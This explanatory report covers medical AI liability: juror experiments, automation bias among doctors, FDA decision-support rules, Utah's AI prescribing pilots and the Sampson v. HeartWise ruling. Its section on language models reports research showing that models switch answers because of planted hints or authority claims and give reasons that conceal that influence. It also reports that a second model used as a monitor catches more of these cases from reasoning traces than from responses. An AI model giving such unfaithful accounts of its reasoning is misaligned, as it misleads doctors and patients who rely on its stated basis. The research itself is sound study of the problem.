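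Juries also decide as groups, which could magnify a difference in how often individual jurors favour the patient. If a court drew twelve jurors at random from people like those in the 2026 experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient about 94% of the time after a single reading and 47% of the time after a double reading. Nobody has tested how deliberation would affect those majorities.

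In England, a judge decides medical negligence claims without a jury, after hearing from experts. The nearest evidence for such a system comes from Germany, where courts appoint their own medical experts. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) presented 248 German doctors, 1,358 German laypeople and 1,202 American laypeople with a hypothetical case in which chemotherapy harmed a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and given her either a standard or a non-standard dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

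The German doctors rated the non-standard dose 6.07 on average when the AI had recommended it and 5.31 when the AI had recommended the standard one. American laypeople rated it 5.16 and 4.74. Since the dose and the harm were the same, the AI's support made the difference. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had reported a similar pattern in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. But all four averages in the newer study were above the midpoint of 4, so most people did not find it unreasonable to reject the AI's advice. The question participants answered resembles the one in *Bolam*, and these figures suggest that a doctor who overruled the software might still find colleagues willing to defend her.

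### What a disagreement means once the error rate is known

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein attributes the harsh verdicts to "magical thinking about AI". People assume that AI is more accurate than it is, and telling them its error rate corrects that assumption.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the error rate should matter. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* (2023), general radiologists found 88% of brain bleeds and correctly cleared 98% of scans without a bleed. Suppose a radiologist with that accuracy reads 100 scans flagged by the AI, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

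| Share of flags that are right | Bleeds she misses | Healthy scans she clears | Chance of a bleed when she disagrees with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 12 | 1 | 92% |
| 80% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 50% | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 93 | 0.6% |

A juror who believes the AI is almost never wrong will conclude the radiologist dismissed a near-certain bleed. If the error rate were the 50% that Bernstein's participants heard, the radiologist would be right in about nine out of ten disagreements with the AI. A court therefore has good reason to let the jury hear the error rate.

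The error rate also has to come from patients like the hospital's own, because a larger share of a tool's flags are false where bleeds are rarer. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports that between 19% and 26% of flags were false for three brain-bleed tools in routine use. But at least a fifth of the scans in that study showed a bleed. In the emergency department described in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), only 176 of 3,902 scans (4.5%) did. If a tool there caught 92% of bleeds and correctly cleared 96% of other scans, as the one in the 2023 validation study did, about 48% of its flags would be false. Without a figure from the hospital's own patients, each side could quote whichever published rate helped its case.

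Disclosure may also make jurors too lenient. In that emergency department, a scan that a radiologist reads as clear without AI has about a 0.6% chance of showing a bleed. If the AI has flagged it, the chance is about 11%, nearly twenty times as high. A flag that is wrong half the time is still a serious warning when the next step is a drug that worsens bleeding. Yet participants who heard the 50% figure sided with the patient no more often than those whose story included no AI.

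Jurors were most lenient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed and only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong. If the radiologist had reached her own conclusion first, that figure supports her, because two separate checks had found nothing. If she had searched less carefully because the AI flagged nothing, as readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment appear to have done, the low error rate may help explain her mistake but does not show that she took care. Jurors would need to know which happened.

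### The pressure to order another test

Radiologists risk a lawsuit if they wrongly overrule an AI flag, but seldom if they recommend an unnecessary scan. American payments in radiology claims averaged about $344,000 between 2010 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both jury experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI. When they go along with a mistaken flag, patients face anxiety and further tests.

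In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. A sham AI system gave wrong results for 12 of the X-rays, including eight from healthy patients whom it flagged. Without AI, the radiologists recommended a scan for these eight patients 51.4% of the time. With AI, they did so 80.5% of the time if they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result, and 86.0% if they believed the result would stay on file.

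These figures clearly show that a false flag influenced the radiologists, but not whether the record did. The gap between 80.5% and 86.0% is about two decisions out of 40, and the radiologists knew that nobody could sue them. Still, the gap complicates a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can help. If accountability means a permanent record of every disagreement with the AI, it might instead encourage radiologists to agree.

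*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 practising radiologists with access to an AI brain-bleed detector. Only 3.1% trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression, but 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. One wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". Some must therefore feel pressure to act on advice they do not believe.

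Whether the resulting tests are needless depends on how often the flags are right. In the table above, when half the flags are right, about one disagreement in nine involves a missed bleed, so asking a colleague to look before giving t-PA seems sensible. When one flag in 20 is right, the figure is about one in 156, and following up every disagreement would mostly expose patients without a bleed to more radiation and worry. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has the same motive to order a test in both situations, unless she expects a jury to learn how often the flags are wrong.

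### Whether a second reading catches errors

The 2026 experiment gives American hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's result. Bernstein and colleagues presume that this also improves accuracy but did not test it, and the benefit probably depends on whether the AI or the radiologist is wrong.

If a radiologist searches an image before seeing the AI's output, a cancer missed by the AI can't make her search less careful. She might still drop a correct finding because the AI did not flag it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists read mammograms first without AI and then with it. Some changed their grades because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment.

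Jurors were more forgiving when the radiologist read the image before seeing the AI's advice, but this order may also make radiologists more likely to reject correct advice, which is the error the jurors were judging. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether or not it was correct. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. AJMC notes that the effect of reading first on liability is unknown when the AI misses an abnormality, which is when reading first is more likely to help patients.

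A second radiologist is a more independent check than having the first look again. In the emergency department study, the first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that AI flagged, and a second radiologist found 16 of them. Virtual Radiologic, an American company that reads scans remotely, uses AI only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the AI and the report conflict, another radiologist reviews the scan and sends it back to the first, Carey reports. This costs less than having two people read every scan. The MASAI trial similarly reserved double reading for the mammograms with the highest AI risk scores.

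When only one radiologist is available, a court can still examine what she did after seeing the flag. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises doctors to write a one-line note whenever they disagree with the software. Calcium deposits are a common cause of false brain-bleed alerts. If she writes that the flagged spot is a deposit already visible on last year's scan, other radiologists can check whether she was right, which they couldn't do from a log showing only that she opened the image twice.

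## Language models that advise doctors and state their reasons

Unlike X-ray classifiers and sepsis alarms, large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can give reasons for their output. When a doctor describes a patient, the model produces a suggested diagnosis and an argument for it, often with references to guidelines or studies. But it generates the argument in the same way as the diagnosis, and the argument may not describe how the model reached that diagnosis.

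### Why stated reasons are further output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software picks one of these words or parts, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If a response gives the diagnosis before the reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the diagnosis, because they did not exist yet.

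Many current systems are "reasoning models", which write a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before responding to the user. The trace can influence the answer because the model takes it in as input. But the model also takes in the original question at every step, so a detail in the question can change the answer without appearing in the trace. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it accurately describes what produced the answer.

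Suppose a doctor tells a language model about a woman with a sudden, severe headache and adds that a colleague suspects a migraine. The model answers "migraine" and cites her past headaches and sensitivity to light. Both facts are true and relevant. But if the model would have recommended an urgent brain scan without the colleague's remark, the remark changed the answer, and the doctor cannot learn this from the response.

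### Experiments with planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Claude's unfaithful traces were on average longer than its faithful ones, so length and detail alone don't show that a trace is faithful.

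How often a model acknowledges that a hint influenced its answer varies widely with the model and the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) showed that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time.

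In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a medical version with 8,627 questions and three models. They added one sentence to each question. In one version, the sentence gave false clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and in another it only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The last two rows of the table come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

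| | R1-14B | OSS-120B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the false evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than false evidence did, and their responses mentioned it less often. Of the GPT-5.4 responses that didn't mention the assertion, 61% gave the planted answer, so about half of all its responses to the assertion were wrong with no sign of the cause. When false evidence misled GPT-5.4, the response nearly always repeated the evidence, which a doctor could have checked against the patient's notes.

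The effect of the assertion depended on its apparent source. When it seemed to come from an authority, GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer 71 percentage points more often than with no assertion. The increase was 53 points when no source was given and 4 points when the assertion seemed to come from the patient. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and later ones may resist such assertions better.

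The reasoning traces revealed more than the responses. In the two models with readable traces, 81% to 98% of traces mentioned the planted sentence. Linzmayer and Elhadad instructed a second AI model to look for signs of outside influence. It detected 78% of the misled decisions from one model's traces and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It detected at most 32% from responses alone. But the companies that sell the leading models withhold the full traces, so a doctor usually sees only the response.

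The planted sentence can influence a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the smallest model, cut them off at various points, attached each beginning to the same question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. The later they cut the trace, the more likely the model was to reach the planted answer. Since the planted sentence was gone, the argument must already have been slanted towards that answer. In other cases the written steps seem to matter little. Among 100 examples in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses without a hint contained at least one step that affected the answer, but only 15% of responses with a hint did. A doctor cannot tell which of these has happened by reading the argument, and research on network internals does not yet give her a way to find out.

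### Three checks a doctor can make

A doctor can test an answer without knowing what produced it. In the headache example, she can check whether the reasons are medically sound. Sensitivity to light occurs with both migraine and bleeding around the brain, so it does not favour the harmless diagnosis. She can also check whether the cited guideline supports the response. Finally, she can compare the facts in the response with the patient's history and symptoms. The model may not have been given the information that the pain peaked within a minute or that the woman takes blood thinners, and either fact would make a scan more urgent.

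None of these checks requires the stated reasons to be faithful to the model's computation. If the reasons are sound, the sources are real and the facts are complete, the doctor has grounds for the decision that she can defend as her own. If she is later sued, other doctors can assess those grounds, as *Bolam* requires.

These checks have limits. A doctor can judge medical soundness only as far as her own knowledge allows, and she is most likely to consult a model when that knowledge is lacking. An argument can also be sound but one-sided, since a case can be made for most plausible diagnoses. She can guard against this by asking for the best case for the main alternative. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that a mistaken diagnosis can spread from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. A doctor who checks the response's facts only against those notes would miss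 the error.

Their results also suggest an easy precaution: a doctor can leave her own suspicion out of the question. Her suspicion is the kind of assertion that misled the models, and it comes from an apparent authority. Without it, the model's answer is more of an independent opinion. If she has already included it, she can ask again without it.

Checking the sources is necessary because language models often guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model that can't answer a factual question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

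These rates cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a guessing rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 admissions of ignorance. A rate of 4% means about two wrong answers and 38 admissions. The second model is much safer for a doctor to use, although both answer the same number correctly. The questions cover many subjects, so the rates for clinical questions may differ, and a medical product that searches the literature before answering should need to guess less. A hospital choosing between models would still benefit from measuring their guessing rates on questions from its own wards.

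### Trials of doctors with language models

Randomised trials show how well doctors use this advice. In an early American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so it was better at diagnosis, at least for written cases. The doctors who used it still gained little, perhaps because they had no training in how to use it.

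Training doctors in AI may help them use language models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 60 doctors who had first taken a course on AI, including language models. The doctors who could use a model scored about 71%, compared with 43% for those with only conventional resources. The two trials used different cases and doctors, so training is only one possible reason for the larger gain.

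Neither trial shows what happens when the advice is wrong. Researchers in Pakistan tested this between June and August 2025 with another group of AI-trained doctors, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases and was free to ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Patel reports in a newsletter that these doctors averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others.

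The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the average across all six understates their effect. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the misled doctors' accuracy on the cases with errors was only about 62%. That is 23 points lower than with correct advice, even though the doctors had learned that language models make mistakes.

Patel describes the difference as a reduction from exposure to AI, but the comparison group also had AI advice, so the trial measures only the effect of errors in that advice. Part of the drop must come from losing the help that correct advice provides, and the trial cannot show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have done alone. Jabbour's X-ray experiment did include that comparison, and participants did worse with biased predictions than without help.

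The same group at Lahore University of Management Sciences has since studied a possible remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again gave doctors six cases, half of them with serious errors in the advice. According to the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, one group of doctors first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then receives each recommendation with a coloured confidence signal, such as red for low confidence. The other group sees only the recommendations.

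A confidence signal could show a doctor how likely a particular answer is to be right, which the model's stated reasons do not. It can do this only if the answers marked as low-confidence are wrong more often than the others. A hospital can test that on past cases, but it has no comparable way to test whether the stated reasons reflect how the model reached its answer.

### The right to "independently review the basis"

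No general American law requires doctors to scrutinise AI advice before following it. The closest rule applies to developers. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the statute, which the government site GovInfo publishes, software for clinicians is exempt if its intended function meets four conditions:

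- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables her to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

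The first condition excludes the X-ray classifiers and mammography software, even if their outputs come with good explanations. The last one comes closest to requiring doctors to scrutinize recommendations, but it concerns only what the developer intends, so a product can meet it even if most doctors accept its recommendations without checking them. The FDA can bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but it must first publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments.

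In its September 2022 guidance on these conditions, the FDA took a narrow view of what counts as a recommendation. Software generally remained a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, gave a single course of action instead of a list of options, or was meant for urgent decisions.

In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position in revised guidance, officially announced in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the revision without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current text, which dates from 29 January and replaced a three-week-old version. The FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option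 is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

Software for urgent decisions is still outside the exemption, but now for a different reason. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved this limit from its discussion of recommendations to its discussion of independent review. A clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time for such a review, and the guidance adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. The FDA lists sepsis and stroke alarms among its examples of software that remains a device. The agency has not defined "time-critical", and the National Law Review warns that the term could cover much of health care.

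### What a doctor could review in a language model

The guidance barely mentions AI. It lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer may have to describe, and it applies the same requirements to all software, however complex or secret. Developers should describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the data behind the software and the results of validation studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. Most of this information concerns reliability and inputs, and a developer could supply it for an opaque model.

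The "basis" of a recommendation is harder to define. It could be whatever caused the software to produce the recommendation, or the evidence that supports it. These are the same in a simple points system, where the points both produce the recommendation and justify it, but the experiments with planted hints show that they can differ in a language model.

The FDA's examples involve both the causes of a recommendation and the evidence for it. One product uses an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails partly because doctors cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Another product, which recommends treatments for kidney failure, passes because it shows doctors the evidence by identifying the practice guidelines and describing how the patient's facts match their criteria.

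If "basis" means causes, a language model cannot meet the condition just by listing the variables that influenced it, because that list is also model output. The developer could instead measure each variable's influence, for example by deleting the potassium result, running the model again and reporting whether the recommendation changes. DeGrave and colleagues used this method when they swapped markers between X-rays. It would take many runs for each patient, because variables can matter in combination, but the result would not depend on the model's description of itself.

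If "basis" means evidence, a language model could qualify by quoting and linking to the guideline it relies on, and listing which of the patient's facts match it and which are missing. The doctor could then make all three checks described above. This reading fits the statute's purpose better, because a doctor who is meant to rely on her own judgement needs good evidence more than a history of the calculation. The guidance would still make it difficult for a general chatbot to qualify, because the developer has to describe the product's intended patients and validation. That is possible for a product that recommends antibiotics, but hardly for one that answers any question a doctor types.

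The exemption does not protect the doctor. If she follows exempt software without reviewing the basis for its advice, the developer can say it never intended her to rely on it that way. This could matter under the American Medical Association's proposal to shield physicians who use an AI product as intended.

The FDA may soon treat language models separately. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, providers and manufacturers sent in hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which supports the general approach, describes a framework for rating devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style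 Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether some devices should have to demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks. Such a test would provide evidence of reliability without relying on the model's stated reasons.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

Two pilots in Utah are intended to go further by removing the doctor from most individual decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office used this power to let the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions by AI, starting in December 2025. The program covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program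 in Utah*. It excludes controlled substances and cannot change a treatment.

A second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in autumn 2026 in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

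Doctronic's stages are similar. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers later check a random sample of about 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the thresholds as 250 patients in real time and another 1,000 afterwards. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so Fortune (2026) was premature in writing in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". At the three-month point, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

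Utah cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, co-author of the tort liability study discussed earlier, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review. It appears to be one under the FDA's guidance. The software analyses photographs of patients' faces, and once the physician stops reviewing prescriptions before patients receive them, it no longer makes recommendations to a health care professional who can review their basis.

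Several other safeguards replace that review. The most important is probably the limit on what the AI can do. Nolla's system can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne, so most mistakes should be minor and reversible. Doctronic's system renews only prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and it refers complex cases to a doctor. Before approving a pilot, Utah also consults outside reviewers, tries to make the product fail and examines the company's insurance policy, according to the Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

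The staged reviews provide some evidence of reliability, but they cannot rule out rare serious errors. If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 600 prescriptions without one, it could still be as high as 0.5%. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error, checking the first 100 has only about a 10% chance of finding one, and checking the first 600 has about a 45% chance.

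Random samples can also miss rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's system renews 10,000 prescriptions and makes ten serious mistakes. A 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The sample would be more likely to catch common faults, such as overlooking kidney disease in one patient in 50. Reviewers could improve their chances of catching rare errors by checking more of the riskier cases, such as elderly patients who take several drugs.

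Reviews can also mislead because of automation bias. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but this bias may have raised that figure if they saw each recommendation before forming an opinion. A better test would have physicians choose a treatment for some patients without seeing the AI's choice. The figure also doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. Up to 4% of recommendations were in dispute, which would be as many as 20 among 500 patients, and a disagreement about the strength of a cream matters much less than one about a missed skin cancer.

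If one of these prescriptions injures a patient in the later stages, no doctor will have reviewed her case, so a court will have no doctor's judgment of it to assess. The court could still examine how the company and its supervising physicians decided that individual review was no longer necessary. Reaching the 100th patient is a weak reason to end review, because it depends on how many people signed up. The decision would be more convincing if they had set in advance how many errors would delay the next stage or bring back physician review, and had kept to that limit.

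## A missed heart condition in Alabama and the division of liability

Courts have seldom had to decide who is responsible when a clinic relies on another company's software and a patient dies. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on the question in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023). The software seems to have been simple, and nobody argued that it was impossible to understand. The court still had to separate the developer's mistakes from the doctors' mistakes, as any court would with a more complex model.

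### A normal report and a death at 29

Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, aged 56, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended a clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned it through a company called Isaac Health. The clinic offered a screening programme of up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

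Sampson had the tests in August 2015, when he was 29. The clinic's staff took the measurements and sent them to Austin, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's proprietary software. The software compared each result with screening protocols and labelled it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

One test was a limited ultrasound scan of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The measurements, which came from the clinic's ultrasound technician, were reported as normal, but Saylor testified that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. Saylor did read the electrocardiogram (EKG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and found it normal. The family's two experts disagreed about it. One, a family doctor, also thought it could pass as normal, but the other, a cardiologist named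 Joseph Salloum, said the recording was so poor that he would have asked for another.

In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson. The report contained advice about his weight, diet, smoking, sleep and anxiety. His mother testified that he asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and that the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed at home on 5 October and died the same day. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a condition that thickens the heart muscle and can fatally disturb its rhythm.

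A doctor could have fully understood the software's output and still missed the condition, because "normal" meant only that a measurement fell within a range. Nobody had shown that these tests suited a man of Sampson's age and family history, and nobody had looked at the images. Salloum testified that HeartWise had built the programme for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put Sampson through it.

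### Why the developer won on negligence

Sampson's widow, Alicia, sued for wrongful death. She accused all the defendants of negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic of fraud as well. The trial court ruled for every defendant without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld only part of that ruling:

| Defendant | Negligence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Ruling upheld | Sent back to the trial court |
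| Isaac Health (the clinic) | Sent back to the trial court | Ruling upheld |
| Nixon and Saylor | Sent back to the trial court | Not alleged |

On negligence, HeartWise relied on its licensing agreement, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". It compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and interprets. Sampson's widow relied on an earlier Alabama case about a child electrocuted by a motel vending machine. The court there had held that a company's contractual duties can extend to outsiders whom it could foreseeably injure. She argued that HeartWise likewise knew the clinic would rely on its reports.

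The court agreed that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and used HeartWise's contract to decide which mistakes the company was responsible for. The contract required HeartWise to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The company could therefore be at fault for entering a measurement wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, but the widow had alleged neither. Her complaint concerned tasks that belonged to the doctors. She alleged that the defendants had misread the EKG and the ultrasound, missed the diagnosis and failed to refer Sampson to a cardiologist.

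She also lacked evidence for a stronger claim, since neither expert testified that the software should have flagged Sampson's heart, and Salloum said he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint had not alleged this. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care. Such claims fall under an Alabama statute that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise.

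Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, writes that the developer escaped liability because its agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is too simple. The clause helped HeartWise, but the ruling does not suggest that it would have defeated a claim that the protocols were wrong. A family with an expert willing to say the protocols were wrong might have reached a jury.

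HeartWise had not escaped the fraud claim either. In court it called the programme a screening tool, but it had promised in a brochure to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease. The claim against the company concerned similar advertising on its website. Sampson's mother remembered the family looking at the site together, and the court thought a jury could find that it had helped persuade him to go to the clinic. One justice dissented, partly because Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it led to his death. A developer that tells doctors not to rely on its product for a diagnosis clearly takes a risk if it tells patients that they can.

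### What the ruling leaves open

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the doctors were negligent. It sent that claim back on procedural grounds because the doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss it. The ruling therefore gives no guidance on how far a doctor may rely on a software report or what she must check herself.

The court also did not discuss opaque models. HeartWise's software was secret, but an expert who obtained the protocols could presumably have compared each range with the medical literature. A neural network contains no such list of ranges, so a family would probably have to use its error rates to show that it was inaccurate, for example by proving that it missed far more cases in young men than its developer should have accepted. The court had no reason to consider whether such evidence would be enough. Sampson's widow did not claim that the software was a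 defective product, so the court did not address whether a developer can be liable without having been careless.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are beginning to hold AI companies responsible for the behaviour of the systems they build and deploy. *Sampson* is consistent with this, because the court accepted that HeartWise could be at fault for its own part of the work. But this helps a patient little if they cannot show which part of the company's work went wrong, and opacity makes that harder.

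### How liability reaches the clinician

Many suppliers use licence terms like HeartWise's to leave responsibility with the people who use the software. According to an opinion piece on the medical site KevinMD (2026), careful clinicians will eventually read these terms and lose trust in the product. It argues that such disclaimers were acceptable when software only scheduled appointments, but not when software writes a suicide risk assessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong, whether or not AI was involved. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

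An indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses, can change who finally pays. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay a patient $600,000 and a hospital to pay her $400,000. If the hospital has indemnified the developer, the hospital bears the full $1 million. If the developer has instead indemnified the hospital for up to $250,000, the hospital bears only $150,000. The patient can still sue both, because she never signed the contract. Some indemnities don't cover malpractice claims, only others such as intellectual property disputes. Whether a court will enforce a clause depends on state law.

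ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports that these clauses increasingly reflect the risks of the particular product. A developer may accept a higher cap for software that supports clinical decisions than for administrative software, and a major update to the AI may require both sides to review the terms. Such a review makes sense because an update can change how often the software is wrong. A large hospital group can negotiate for these terms, but a small clinic probably has to accept what the developer offers.

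Jurors may also blame the clinician. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued that jurors are likely to blame her too much. People tend to blame whoever seems to have been in control. A doctor who can accept or reject an AI recommendation appears to be in control, even if she can't tell which recommendations are wrong. She must avoid both following bad advice and rejecting good advice, which may be more than any human can do.

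The experiments with mock jurors support only part of this argument. Participants were harsh on radiologists who overruled a correct AI finding, and *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported the same danger in November. But in the German and American cancer experiment, participants found a doctor's decision more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Jurors may therefore be more forgiving of a doctor who follows wrong advice than the argument predicts.

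*Sampson* is also not clearly an example of undue blame. The doctors did not need to understand the software to see that a 29-year-old worried about an inherited heart defect might need a full heart scan. The argument that blame is undue is much stronger for a nurse using a sepsis alarm, who cannot find out on her own how many patients it misses.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

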